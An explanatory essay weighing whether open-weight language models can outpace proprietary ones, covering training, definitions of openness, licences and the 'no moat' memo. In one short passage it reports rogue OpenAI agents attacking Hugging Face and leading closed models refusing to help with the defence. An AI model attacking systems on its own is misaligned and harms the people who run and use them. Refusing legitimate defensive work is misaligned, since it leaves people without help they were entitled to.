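# Can open-weight AI models improve faster than proprietary ones? Community iteration, its historical precedents and the evidence

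## Open-weight and proprietary models, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. A model's abilities depend mostly on its weights, a very long list of numbers that its developer sets by training it on enormous amounts of text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to the models, which are therefore called proprietary, or closed. Other companies, including Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China, put weights on the internet for anyone to download, and models released this way are called open-weight.

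People who favour publishing model weights often predict that open models will improve faster than closed ones because anyone can work on them. They cite the Linux operating system and Wikipedia as precedents. The prediction is hard to test, partly because it combines several claims that need different evidence. Separating these claims requires some knowledge of how developers make a model and what a download contains.

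### How a model is made

The developer starts with data: web pages, books, computer code and much else, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, turns this text into one very long guessing exercise. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training software looks up the token that did follow and computes a penalty, which engineers call the loss:

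loss = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one in two gives a penalty of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Calculus shows which way to move each weight to make the penalty slightly smaller, and the software moves every weight a small step that way, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Grammar and chemistry both help with prediction, so the weights come to encode a good deal of each without anyone programming them in. *Open-weight models*, a collection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that training data per active weight in open-weight models has grown about threefold a year since 2022.

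A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it answers questions poorly. Fine-tuning fixes much of this by training the model further, in the same way, on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning then uses scores instead of examples. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the steps that led to high grades more probable. Engineers call everything after pretraining post-training.

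These later stages can improve a model considerably. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and had a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by late October. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the newer model is K3 with far more computing power used for post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. On the company's own test of long coding jobs, the score rose from about 56% to 61%. Moonshot did not have to repeat pretraining, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that outsiders can improve a model they have downloaded, but it did need a great deal of computing power.

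A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and release is the decision about who gets that file. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per weight. Running the model means loading the weights into the memory of specialised chips and using them in multiplications for every token of output. K3.1 Pro has the same number of weights but activates only about 104 billion of them at a time, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through a small part of the network.

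### What a download allows

A customer of a closed model sends text to the owner's servers and gets text back. The owner sets the price, decides which requests the model will refuse, and can change or retire the model. Some owners have also sold fine-tuning, done on their own machines and within limits they set, but the customer never receives the fine-tuned model.

Users who have a model's weights can make most of those decisions themselves. Amazon (2026), announcing its own open-weight model Ergo, said customers like being able to run a model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. Users can also host the model for other people, which could help a developer that is short of computers. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after K3's launch because it didn't have enough computers to meet demand, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing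 the race*. Publishing the weights would let other firms serve the model from their own computers. Researchers can also look inside an open-weight model and see which internal values become active on which inputs, which no paid text service lets them do.

Two episodes from 2026 show what control can mean in practice. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), the US government abruptly took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market for a time in June. No government could do the same to open weights that thousands of people have already copied. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay by the software industry analysts RedMonk, describes an attack by rogue OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, the website where most developers post their weights. Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models for help with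 the defence, but the models refused because of their safeguards. The staff turned instead to GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The main safety objection to open weights is that attackers can also use models without such safeguards.

The openness of these models has limits. K3 is too big for almost anyone to run at home, as RedMonk points out, so many users still have to rent servers, though they can choose the provider. Licences can attach conditions to commercial use. The weights alone don't include the data and code that produced them, so a downloaded model is easier to modify than to rebuild.

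Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it works with both open and closed models. The developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and uses the answers as training examples for a second model, which picks up much of the first one's ability at a fraction of the cost. If the developer has the strong model's weights, it can also train the second model on the full set of probabilities behind each answer, which carries more information than the text alone. But distillation also works with just the text, which anyone can buy from a closed model.

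Much distillation is routine, as when a developer uses its own larger model to train a smaller one. RedMonk notes that Google distills its small Gemma models from its larger Gemini models, and Anthropic distills Haiku from Opus. Distilling a competitor's model, however, usually breaks the terms of service. US officials and companies have accused Chinese developers of doing this, though RedMonk describes the accusations as unsubstantiated. Whether or not they are true, an open model can in principle improve by drawing on a closed one, and a rising score does not show where the improvement came from.

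### From AlexNet to Kimi K3.1 Pro

It was once normal to publish model weights. Researchers distributed those of AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, in 2012, and OpenAI published those of its first language model, GPT-1, in June 2018. In 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for nine months, citing worries about spam and offensive output, and it never released the weights of GPT-3, which came out in 2020. By then the commercial value of these models was becoming clear, and the leading American labs mostly kept their best work private from then on. Meta, by contrast, offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023. Somebody posted them publicly within about a week, and hobbyists were soon running and modifying them on ordinary computers. In July Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

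These open models were well behind proprietary ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, combined four tests into one score and put Llama 2 at 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 was within 1.5 points of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same kind of combined score. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained with heavy reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Investors reacted, and the chipmaker Nvidia briefly lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around then.

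OpenAI returned to open weights in 2025 with gpt-oss, but Chinese developers led open-weight development in 2026. In April, the three leading open-weight models came from Moonshot, the phone maker Xiaomi and DeepSeek, according to *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent company that runs many developers' models through the same tests. Meta launched its new Muse Spark as a closed model. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited Hugging Face data in which Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year.

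In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the strongest closed model on most measures. It scores 65 on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon is third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The order depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law.

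Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November, leads the open-weight models, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, leads the American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) placed the Kimi model about three months behind the best closed models and Ergo about six, measured from the day a closed model first reached the same score.

### Three claims that sound like one

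"Open models will win because everyone can work on them" contains at least three claims about progress:

1. Open models improve at a faster rate than closed ones.
2. Open models will match or pass the frontier, meaning the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached.
3. Open publication speeds up the whole field, closed labs included.

Let C(t) be the best closed model's score at date t, and O(t) the best open-weight model's score on the same tests. The claim about rate holds over a period if O gains more than C during it. The claim about the frontier holds if O(t) is at least C(t) at some future date. Testing the claim about the field would require comparing both curves with those we would have seen if nobody had published weights, which we cannot observe.

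Open models could improve faster than closed ones and still take years to catch up. Suppose that in one year the best closed model goes from 100 to 130 points and the best open one from 60 to 95. The open model has gained 35 points against 30, and at those rates it needs another seven years to catch up. Its pace may not last, because a developer who trails can read about methods that already work and distil from stronger models, and both kinds of help run out as it reaches the frontier. Fast progress from behind is therefore to be expected of any competent follower, open or closed.

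A small lag is even weaker evidence that open models are catching up, though people often cite it as proof. If open models always trail by a fixed time L, then O(t) = C(t − L). The open curve is the closed curve shifted to the right, and the gap can stay small without ever closing. Epoch AI's estimates of the average lag, about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, fit a constant lag better than a shrinking one. The claim that open models are now "good enough" doesn't show that they are catching up either. RedMonk argues that what matters is when open models reach the level that made AI coding tools broadly useful in late 2025, and that they had done so by the summer of 2026. That may well be the right question for a buyer, but any follower that keeps improving will eventually reach a fixed level, whether or not it gains on the leader.

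Open models start from behind, so they must improve faster than closed ones for a while to reach the frontier. But they could catch up for reasons that have little to do with openness. Closed labs might hold back their best systems, and Raschka cautions that they may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. The result also depends on what is measured. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of its Intelligence Index in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model, open or closed, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. On a set of very hard reasoning and knowledge questions, it scored 37% and the leader scored 68%. Across the whole index, the switch to the new tests widened the open models' deficit from 3 points to 12. A trend that mixes scores from before and after such a change does not measure either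 side's rate of improvement.

The claim about the whole field can be true even if open models gain no ground on closed ones. Xinhua reported that Moonshot published a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure along with K3's weights, and engineers at closed labs such as OpenAI can read them too. If closed labs use this material, C rises along with O, and might rise more, because labs with more computing power can get more out of a good idea. Distillation can have the opposite result, in which open models close the gap but the frontier moves no faster than before. Lag figures are not enough to test this claim, which requires tracing specific methods from open releases into closed models.

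The three claims don't specify who did the work, but the popular version includes a cause, "because everyone can work on them". This is community iteration, the repeated improvement of a shared model by people outside the organisation that made it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model available, is good evidence that open models can stay near the frontier. It is almost no evidence that outsiders keep them there, because its gains over K3 came from Moonshot's own staff and computers.

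## What "open" means in practice

How much outsiders can improve a model depends first on what its developer releases. In ordinary software, anyone with the source code can change it and rebuild the program from it. A language model has no single equivalent of source code. Its developer can publish some of the weights, code, data and training settings and withhold the rest, and people have called nearly every combination "open".

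### The parts of a release

| Part | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The numbers that training produced | Run the model (with inference code), inspect its internal values, fine-tune it |
| Inference code | The program that loads the weights and computes an answer, including the layout of the network | Run the model, see how it processes each token, adapt it to other chips |
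| Training code | The programs that carried out pretraining and post-training | Inspect the method and apply it to other data |
| Training data | The text and other material the model learned from | Search it for errors and bias; with the training code, reproduce the model or change its pretraining |
| Training recipe | The settings, the mix of data, and the steps for selecting and filtering it | Build a similar model from similar data with less trial and error |
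| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during training | Study when abilities appear; restart training partway through with different data |
| Licence | The legal terms attached to the other parts | Find out who may do any of the above, and for what purpose |

An open-weight release usually includes the weights, the inference code, a licence and a technical report, which is enough for fine-tuning. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) give the example of training a general model further on Stephen Sondheim's musicals so that it writes lyrics in his style. They regard such changes as tinkering. They compare pretraining to lossy compression, because the weights keep only some of what was in the data, so nobody can work backwards from the weights to the data. An outsider who wants a larger network or a different design has to pretrain again, and needs data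 to do it. They argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3.

This understates what people can do with weights. Moonshot turned K3 into K3.1 Pro through post-training alone, and distillation can pass much of a model's ability to a network with a different design. But Nobel and colleagues are right that weights alone rarely show why a model has a particular flaw. They give the example of some chatbots' overuse of the word "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in the training text, though outsiders can't confirm this without access to that text.

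Reproducing a model takes its code, data and training recipe, plus a lot of computing power. Even then an exact copy is unlikely, because developers themselves struggle to repeat a training run reliably. The form of the data also matters. Geneformer, a model of gene activity, had a permissive licence and a published training set, but the set was already tokenised. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) describes a user who had to ask the maintainers for the original data in order to try other network designs.

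### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. By early December at least 20 organisations had endorsed it, among them the software companies Suse and Mozilla, according to Cassel (2024), in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*. An AI system counts as open source if its terms give everyone four freedoms:

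1. to use it for any purpose without asking permission;
2. to study how it works and inspect its components;
3. to modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
4. to share it, modified or not, for any purpose.

The definition also requires access to the "preferred form" for making modifications, since permission is of little use without the materials. The phrase comes from the older software definition, where it means source code as a programmer would want to edit it. For machine learning, it covers the weights and other parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and what the definition calls data information. The same test applies to weights alone, so a developer who calls its weights "open source" has to supply the code and data information behind them.

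Most of the argument has been about data information. The developer must give enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, including a full description of all the training data, where it came from, and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list where to get any data that is publicly available or for sale. It can withhold data that it cannot share, such as medical records, but still has to describe it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a hospital should be able to create a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. The same page says developers must share any data they are free to reshare, which is firmer than the definition's own wording.

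### Too lax, or too strict

Critics who want a stricter definition object first to withheld training data. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, written for the Software Freedom Conservancy, Kühn (2024) objected that the public cannot reproduce a system whose training set is private. He blamed the definition's leniency on the Open Source Initiative's refusal to publish one that no existing system could meet, which he thought let companies already in the market set the standard. He would have published recommendations and waited, perhaps a decade, for a better answer. He did not claim to have that answer, and said he was unsure whether fully public, freely licensed training data was the only acceptable basis.

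The security writer Bruce Schneier argued more bluntly in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that a neural network's training data is its source code, because the data is how the model gets programmed. He also wrongly claimed that the definition permits secret training mechanisms, when it requires the complete training code.

The Open Source Initiative rejects the comparison between training data and source code. People can reliably rebuild the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) from its source code, whereas a model picks up its abilities during training in ways its makers can't fully predict. Volunteers who examined real systems during the drafting concluded that the training code and data-processing code mattered more for modifying a model than the data did. The organisation also argues that a developer may have the legal right to train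 on some material but not to share it, and that the rules differ between countries. Requiring developers to release all their training data would confine open-source AI to models trained only on open data, which the organisation expects to be a tiny niche. Mozilla defended the compromise on similar grounds but said it wanted open datasets to become more common.

Others have looked for support in the history of free software. All Things Open, an open-source publisher, pointed out that the widely used GNU General Public License also defines source code as the preferred form for making modifications. Some defenders of the rule have compared private training data to the closed operating-system libraries that free programs often depend on. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, contains a good reply. You can run the text editor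 Emacs on Apple's closed macOS and still check that Emacs behaves as it should. Training data shapes everything a model does, so it can't be set aside in the same way.

Much of this disagreement seems to come from people having different modifications in mind. Nobody needs the pretraining data to fine-tune a model, so the definition already requires more than enough for that. Someone who wants to change the pretraining needs the data or a good substitute, so a description of the data is enough only if a substitute exists. A hospital could substitute its own patient data for another hospital's, but a small research group may not have a substitute for a private archive of licensed books.

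Other critics think the definition is too strict. Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) reported that Meta disagreed with it from the start. A Meta spokesperson quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024) said there was "no single open source AI definition". AI Alliance's *Defining Open Source AI* warned that a single demanding definition could reduce developers' incentives to release leading models.

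The critics are right that leading models don't meet the standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes an August 2026 audit of sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the definition requires. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma found much the same in *Untangling AI Openness*, which examines ten prominent models part by part. Six of the ten had public weights, four of these under permissive licences. Only Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B also had public training code, and only some of its data was public.

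But volunteers testing the definition found five models that met it: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. These were research models, much weaker than the commercial leaders of the time, so Kühn's complaint and Meta's can both be fair. The drafters did fit the rule to systems that already existed, but not to the ones most people use. That doesn't seem a good reason to relax the definition, because leading models that fail it can still accurately be called "open-weight". The AI Alliance's worry would be more convincing with an example of a company that kept its weights private because of the definition, and Chinese developers have continued to publish weights without meeting it.

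### Grading openness

A pass-or-fail test gives no credit for partial openness. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, grade releases instead. They separate completeness, meaning how many parts a developer has released, from openness, meaning whether the licences on those parts are free of restrictions. Their framework lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class before it:

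- Class III, Open Model: the network's architecture, the final weights, test results, and documents describing the model and its data.
- Class II, Open Tooling: also the training, inference and testing code, and the test data.
- Class I, Open Science: also the training data, the code that prepared it, intermediate checkpoints and a full research paper.

A release does not qualify for a class if any component required for that class has a restrictive licence. If the component is required for Class III, the release does not qualify for any class. The exception is training data, which Class I accepts under any licence or none. Developers classify their own models, and others can file disputes.

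The classes do not line up with the Open Source AI Definition. A model can reach Class III without training code, which the definition requires. A model that meets the definition by describing private data can reach Class II at most, because Class I requires the data itself.

Choksi and colleagues propose a simpler scheme, the Dual Openness Framework, which separates process openness from use openness. Process openness means outsiders have what they need to replicate the model exactly, including the data, the training documentation and even the random starting numbers. Use openness means people may use the model without restrictions. In software the two mostly go together, because anyone who can read the source code can work out roughly how the program works. Weights can't be read this way, so a developer can offer one kind of openness without the other.

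All four combinations exist. Geneformer is open in both senses. OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper-large-v2 has a permissive licence, but OpenAI has not released its training data or training code, so it is open only for use. BLOOM, a multilingual model built by a large research collaboration called BigScience, had an open process, but its licence forbids certain uses. Meta's Llama 3 is open in neither sense.

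The framework's inventors set a very high standard for process openness but do not apply it consistently. They count OrangeMix as process-open, although nobody could rebuild it from scratch with the published materials. It is an image generator that one person made by merging other models, some of which drew on a leaked commercial model. The distinction is still useful for judging whether a community can improve a model, because use restrictions determine who may take part and process openness determines how deep their changes can go.

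### Licences and hard cases

A licence is the easiest part of a release to check, but it can mislead. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence, and kept its training code and data private. xAI did the same with Grok-1 under Apache 2.0, a similar licence. Anyone can run these models, change them and sell the result, but neither meets the Open Source AI Definition. This combination is common. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have licences the Initiative approves for software, though this does not mean they meet its definition for AI.

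Software licences may not suit weights. White and colleagues argue that weights are data and belong under data licences, since most software licences do not address the right to modify and redistribute data. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright covers weights, so its definition requires approved "licences" for code but only approved "terms" for weights. White and colleagues also cite a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence, so a careful company would be unsure what it may do with those models.

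The best-known dispute is over Llama, which Meta calls open source. The Llama 3.2 licence forbids certain uses and requires any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to get separate permission from Meta. Nobel and colleagues point out that these terms break the older software definition's rules against discriminating between users and between purposes. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* makes the same case and objects that newer versions also exclude people in the European Union. Meta could fix most of these problems by editing the licence, but the training data would still be missing.

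Hardly any developers have 700 million users, so that limit rarely affects the people who might improve Llama. Other terms matter more to them. As Choksi and colleagues note, the Llama 3 licence prohibits using the model's outputs to train other models, which rules out distillation into a rival design. Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned version must put "Llama 3" in its name.

The terms for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, were lighter. Moonshot AI used the MIT licence with one extra paragraph, which requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display "Kimi K2" prominently in their interface. A big company therefore only has to credit Moonshot to build on K2, whereas it may need Meta's permission to build on Llama. Willison notes that Moonshot changed the licence for K3, though Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3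 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* describes the new licence as a modified MIT licence. Moonshot published training infrastructure with K3, which is more than most open-weight developers offer, but Yicai Global's account of the release does not mention training data.

The Open Source Initiative thinks BLOOM, by contrast, would probably meet its definition if BigScience changed the legal terms. It says the same of StarCoder2, a programming model, and Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates. BigScience restricted how people can use BLOOM to prevent harm, which many people would consider more responsible than releasing a model with no conditions. But the definition rules out such restrictions because it requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose.

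A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and training data, or with enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. The best-known series is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers, and Mozilla says its weights, data and training code were all released. Mozilla's audit result therefore applies only to the notable releases it examined. An outsider who suspects that some of a fully open model's training data does harm can remove that data, repeat the training, perhaps at a smaller scale, and compare the results. Outsiders cannot run that experiment on Kimi K3 or DeepSeek R1.

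### Publishing a model and developing one in public

Open release differs from open development. A company that works in private for a year and then publishes the weights, the code and all the data has made an open release. Outsiders can learn from it and build on it, but they had no part in making the model, and the company has no obligation to use what they produce. In open development, people outside the core team can follow the work as it happens and contribute to it, for example by proposing data or testing a change to the training code.

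Open-source software projects often do both, and advocates of community iteration usually have this practice in mind. Nobel and colleagues describe the two main tools, pull requests and forks. A pull request is a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge into the shared version. For example, the chipmakers Intel and AMD regularly contribute code so that Linux works well on their hardware, which benefits everyone else who uses it. A fork is a separate copy that a group develops in its own direction. Nobel and colleagues argue that neither tool works for a model that is only open-weight. Maintainers can read a change to source code and judge what it will do, but a change to the weights is a very large set of altered numbers, and no one can predict its effects without understanding how the model was trained. A fine-tuned copy is not quite a fork either, because its owner cannot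 redo the pretraining.

This difficulty is smaller in open development, because much of the collaboration happens before the weights exist. Code, lists of data sources and descriptions of experiments are all text, so people can propose and debate changes to them as they would in a software project. White and colleagues name early models that volunteer and research communities built this way: GPT-Neo from the group EleutherAI, BLOOM, and SantaCoder from the BigCode project. Marin, which began at Stanford University, plans and records its training experiments in a public code repository.

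Open development and open release don't always go together. BigScience developed BLOOM in the open but restricted how it could be used, while DeepSeek developed R1 in private and released its weights with almost no restrictions. OLMo is a very complete release, but the institute's own staff lead the work.

Developers build the best open-weight models of 2026 privately, then release the weights. Users can improve the copies they download, but these improvements do not automatically reach the developer or carry over to its next model. Nobel and colleagues warn that outsiders must redo their changes whenever the underlying model advances. Someone who fine-tuned Kimi K3 in August 2026 would have had to repeat the work in November to benefit from K3.1 Pro.

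## The argument for community iteration, premise by premise

Advocates of open models still expect outside work to add up to faster progress. The best-known statement of this view is a memo that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated to colleagues in April 2023. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, identified him as the author and explained the memo's metaphor of a moat, a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away from a profitable business. After someone posted the text on a public chat server, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on SemiAnalysis in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it. According to TechYes, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought the memo was genuine and also disagreed with its conclusions, though he admitted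 he hadn't read it in detail.

### What the memo claimed

Meta's LLaMA had leaked about a month before Sernau wrote, and what people did with it alarmed him. Within ten days of the leak, a hobbyist had it running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a playing card. The next day, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the developer Eric Wang showed that the same fine-tuning could run in hours on one consumer graphics card. Vicuna, from a group across several universities, followed within a week and cost $300 to train. Sernau complained that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

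Sernau concluded that the gap was closing "astonishingly quickly". *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) gives the figures from the chart behind this claim, in which GPT-4 graded each model's answers and ChatGPT scored 100%. LLaMA scored 68%, Alpaca 76% two weeks later, and Vicuna 92% a week after that, one point behind Google's chatbot, Bard. Sernau rightly called the grading method suspect. Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, so it had learned to write like the model at the top of the chart, and the grader was also an OpenAI model. Even Llama 2, which Meta released a few months later, was well behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

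The technical heart of the memo is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune. A language model stores most of its weights in large square grids of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in a matrix W with d rows and d columns, which is d² numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices instead, A with d rows and r columns and B with r rows and d columns, whose product is the change:

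W′ = W + AB

A LoRA update of rank r to a d × d weight matrix takes only 2dr numbers. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, that is about 65,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million, or 256 times fewer, and a smaller r reduces the number further. Sernau wrote that a typical LoRA update cost around $100 and took less than a day to train.

He also thought the updates would accumulate. One person could add instruction-following, another dialogue, and a third tool use. Each update is simple (it has low rank, at most r), but ten updates with r = 8 can add up to a change of rank 80. A small model that thousands of people improve every day should therefore overtake a large one that its owner rarely updates, because pretraining a new large model discards everything people had added to the old one.

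Sernau predicted that nobody would pay for a restricted model if a free one were "comparable in quality", and that secrets would leak anyway because researchers keep changing employers. He called Meta the "one clear winner", since outsiders were improving its design for free and it could put their work straight into its products. He wanted Google to publish the weights of some small models and lead the open community, as it had done with Chrome and Android. His precedent was image generation, where the open Stable Diffusion had attracted marketplaces and user interfaces that OpenAI's closed DALL-E never got. He admitted that language models might turn out differently.

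### How its predictions have fared

Google took the advice and released the Gemma models, and OpenAI later released gpt-oss, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts. The same paper describes open models narrowing the performance gap in the years after the memo, so Sernau was also right that the gap was closing, at least until early 2025.

He was wrong about model size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, over 200 times as many as the 13-billion-weight models he admired and about five times as many as the 540-billion-weight model he thought was slowing Google down. K3.1 Pro activates only about 104 billion weights for each token, but that is still eight times as many as Vicuna has in total. Open developers caught up by building large models themselves. His argument for the value of post-training still holds, since post-training turned K3 into K3.1 Pro, although it cost more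 than $100.

Meta did not win either. According to a16z, a venture capital firm that backs open-source AI, Alibaba's Qwen became the most widely adopted open model family in January 2026, with over 700 million downloads. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model that spring.

The prediction about paying customers is harder to judge. a16z and OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models, found that open Chinese models handled as much as 30% of AI usage in some weeks of 2025. *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more companies were warming to open-weight models by August 2026. But people still pay for closed models on a large scale. Sernau's defenders can reply that he only predicted that customers would leave once free models were comparable, and the best closed models have stayed ahead. The prediction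 then depends on open models catching up, which is the point in dispute.

Sernau also wrote that Google was not "positioned to win this arms race". Google's Gemini 3 beat every rival in late 2025 and panicked OpenAI, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), but by August 2026 Google had fallen behind the other leading American labs and even some open Chinese models. Gemini 4 Neon then returned it to third place on Artificial Analysis's index. The memo's boldest claim was that open alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI. Sernau gave no date, and three and a half years later this has not happened.

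### The wider case for openness

The memo's argument depends on cheap fine-tuning. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, makes a deeper argument about how science works. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says that labs slow themselves down as they become more secretive. Researchers who don't publish have nobody outside to challenge them, and he has seen ideas that looked amazing rise through the hierarchy of industrial labs without anyone checking them. He adds that good scientists are reluctant to work where they can't discuss their results. He also argues that hard problems need the whole scientific community, so a problem that a team solves in secret "probably was not that difficult to begin with".

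The strength of this argument depends on what AI still lacks. LeCun believes that human-level AI requires several conceptual breakthroughs, and a larger community is more likely to find them. His argument is weaker if existing methods mostly need more computing power and careful engineering. He also concedes that companies have good reason to stop publishing as work gets closer to a product. His argument concerns published research more than published weights, and a company can release either without the other.

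LeCun has sometimes gone further. At a United Nations event in June 2026, he said a worldwide open effort "could actually surpass the proprietary systems" (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*). He was talking mainly about countries that can't afford to build leading models alone.

Jim Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and other shared software. In Zemlin (2025), *We Have No Moat*, he revived Sernau's memo and claimed that the closed labs' head start had shrunk to 24 hours. His example was Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Hugging Face published an open version a day later, and at least five others appeared. But Deep Research consists of a language model and software that directs it through a series of steps, and people copied only the software in a day. Zemlin admits that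 the first copy was not yet comparable to the original. Even a perfect copy would have shown how quickly open developers can follow, not whether they can lead.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, objects to the waste of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each paying for nearly identical training runs, while Chinese labs share the cost by releasing their work. He made the complaint in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on hitting 10M developers* (2025). In VentureBeat's *Why open source AI became an American national priority*, he wrote that openness speeds up experiments and lets innovations build on one another. According to Quartz (2026), he told CNBC on 3 August 2026 that he wouldn't be surprised if Chinese labs led the frontier by the end of that year or in 2027. With less than a month of 2026 left, the best Chinese model is about three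 months behind by Raschka's measure. The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* points out that Delangue's company makes its money by hosting open models, which is a reason to check his forecasts.

The most recent collective statement, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is more cautious. The 25 organisations that signed it in July 2026, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the Linux Foundation, compare open weights to open-source software and say that openness will increase competition, lower costs and let more people find and fix flaws. They don't predict that open models will overtake closed ones, and they suggest keeping "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using cheaper specialised models for everything else.

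### Four premises

The strongest argument draws on each of these people. Nobody knows in advance which ideas will improve a model, so progress depends on how many good ideas people try and how quickly others build on the ones that work. A company can hire only so many researchers, and they can learn only from each other. If the company publishes its model, thousands of people can try ideas, keep what works and build on each other's results. Closed labs repeat each other's experiments and don't catch each other's mistakes. Open models should therefore improve faster and eventually take the lead.

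This conclusion needs four premises:

1. **Access.** Releasing a model lets many people outside the developer work on it.
2. **Merging.** Their improvements can be combined and returned to a shared model, so that contributors build on each other's work.
3. **Means.** Outsiders can pay for the kind of work that moves the frontier.
4. **Advantage.** Open developers gain more from their discoveries than closed labs do, even though closed labs can read them too.

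The access, merging and means premises would be enough to show that a community can improve a model quickly. The argument also needs the advantage premise to show that the community would gain on the closed labs, because without an advantage it could be very productive and still never catch up.

Access is the best-supported premise. Hugging Face had 10 million registered developers by June 2025, who were adding about 8,600 models, datasets and apps a day. Most of these uploads are probably not improvements, so the figure is better evidence of who can take part than of what they achieve. Access also shrinks as models grow. Someone with a good laptop could fine-tune a LLaMA model in an evening but can't load Kimi K3.

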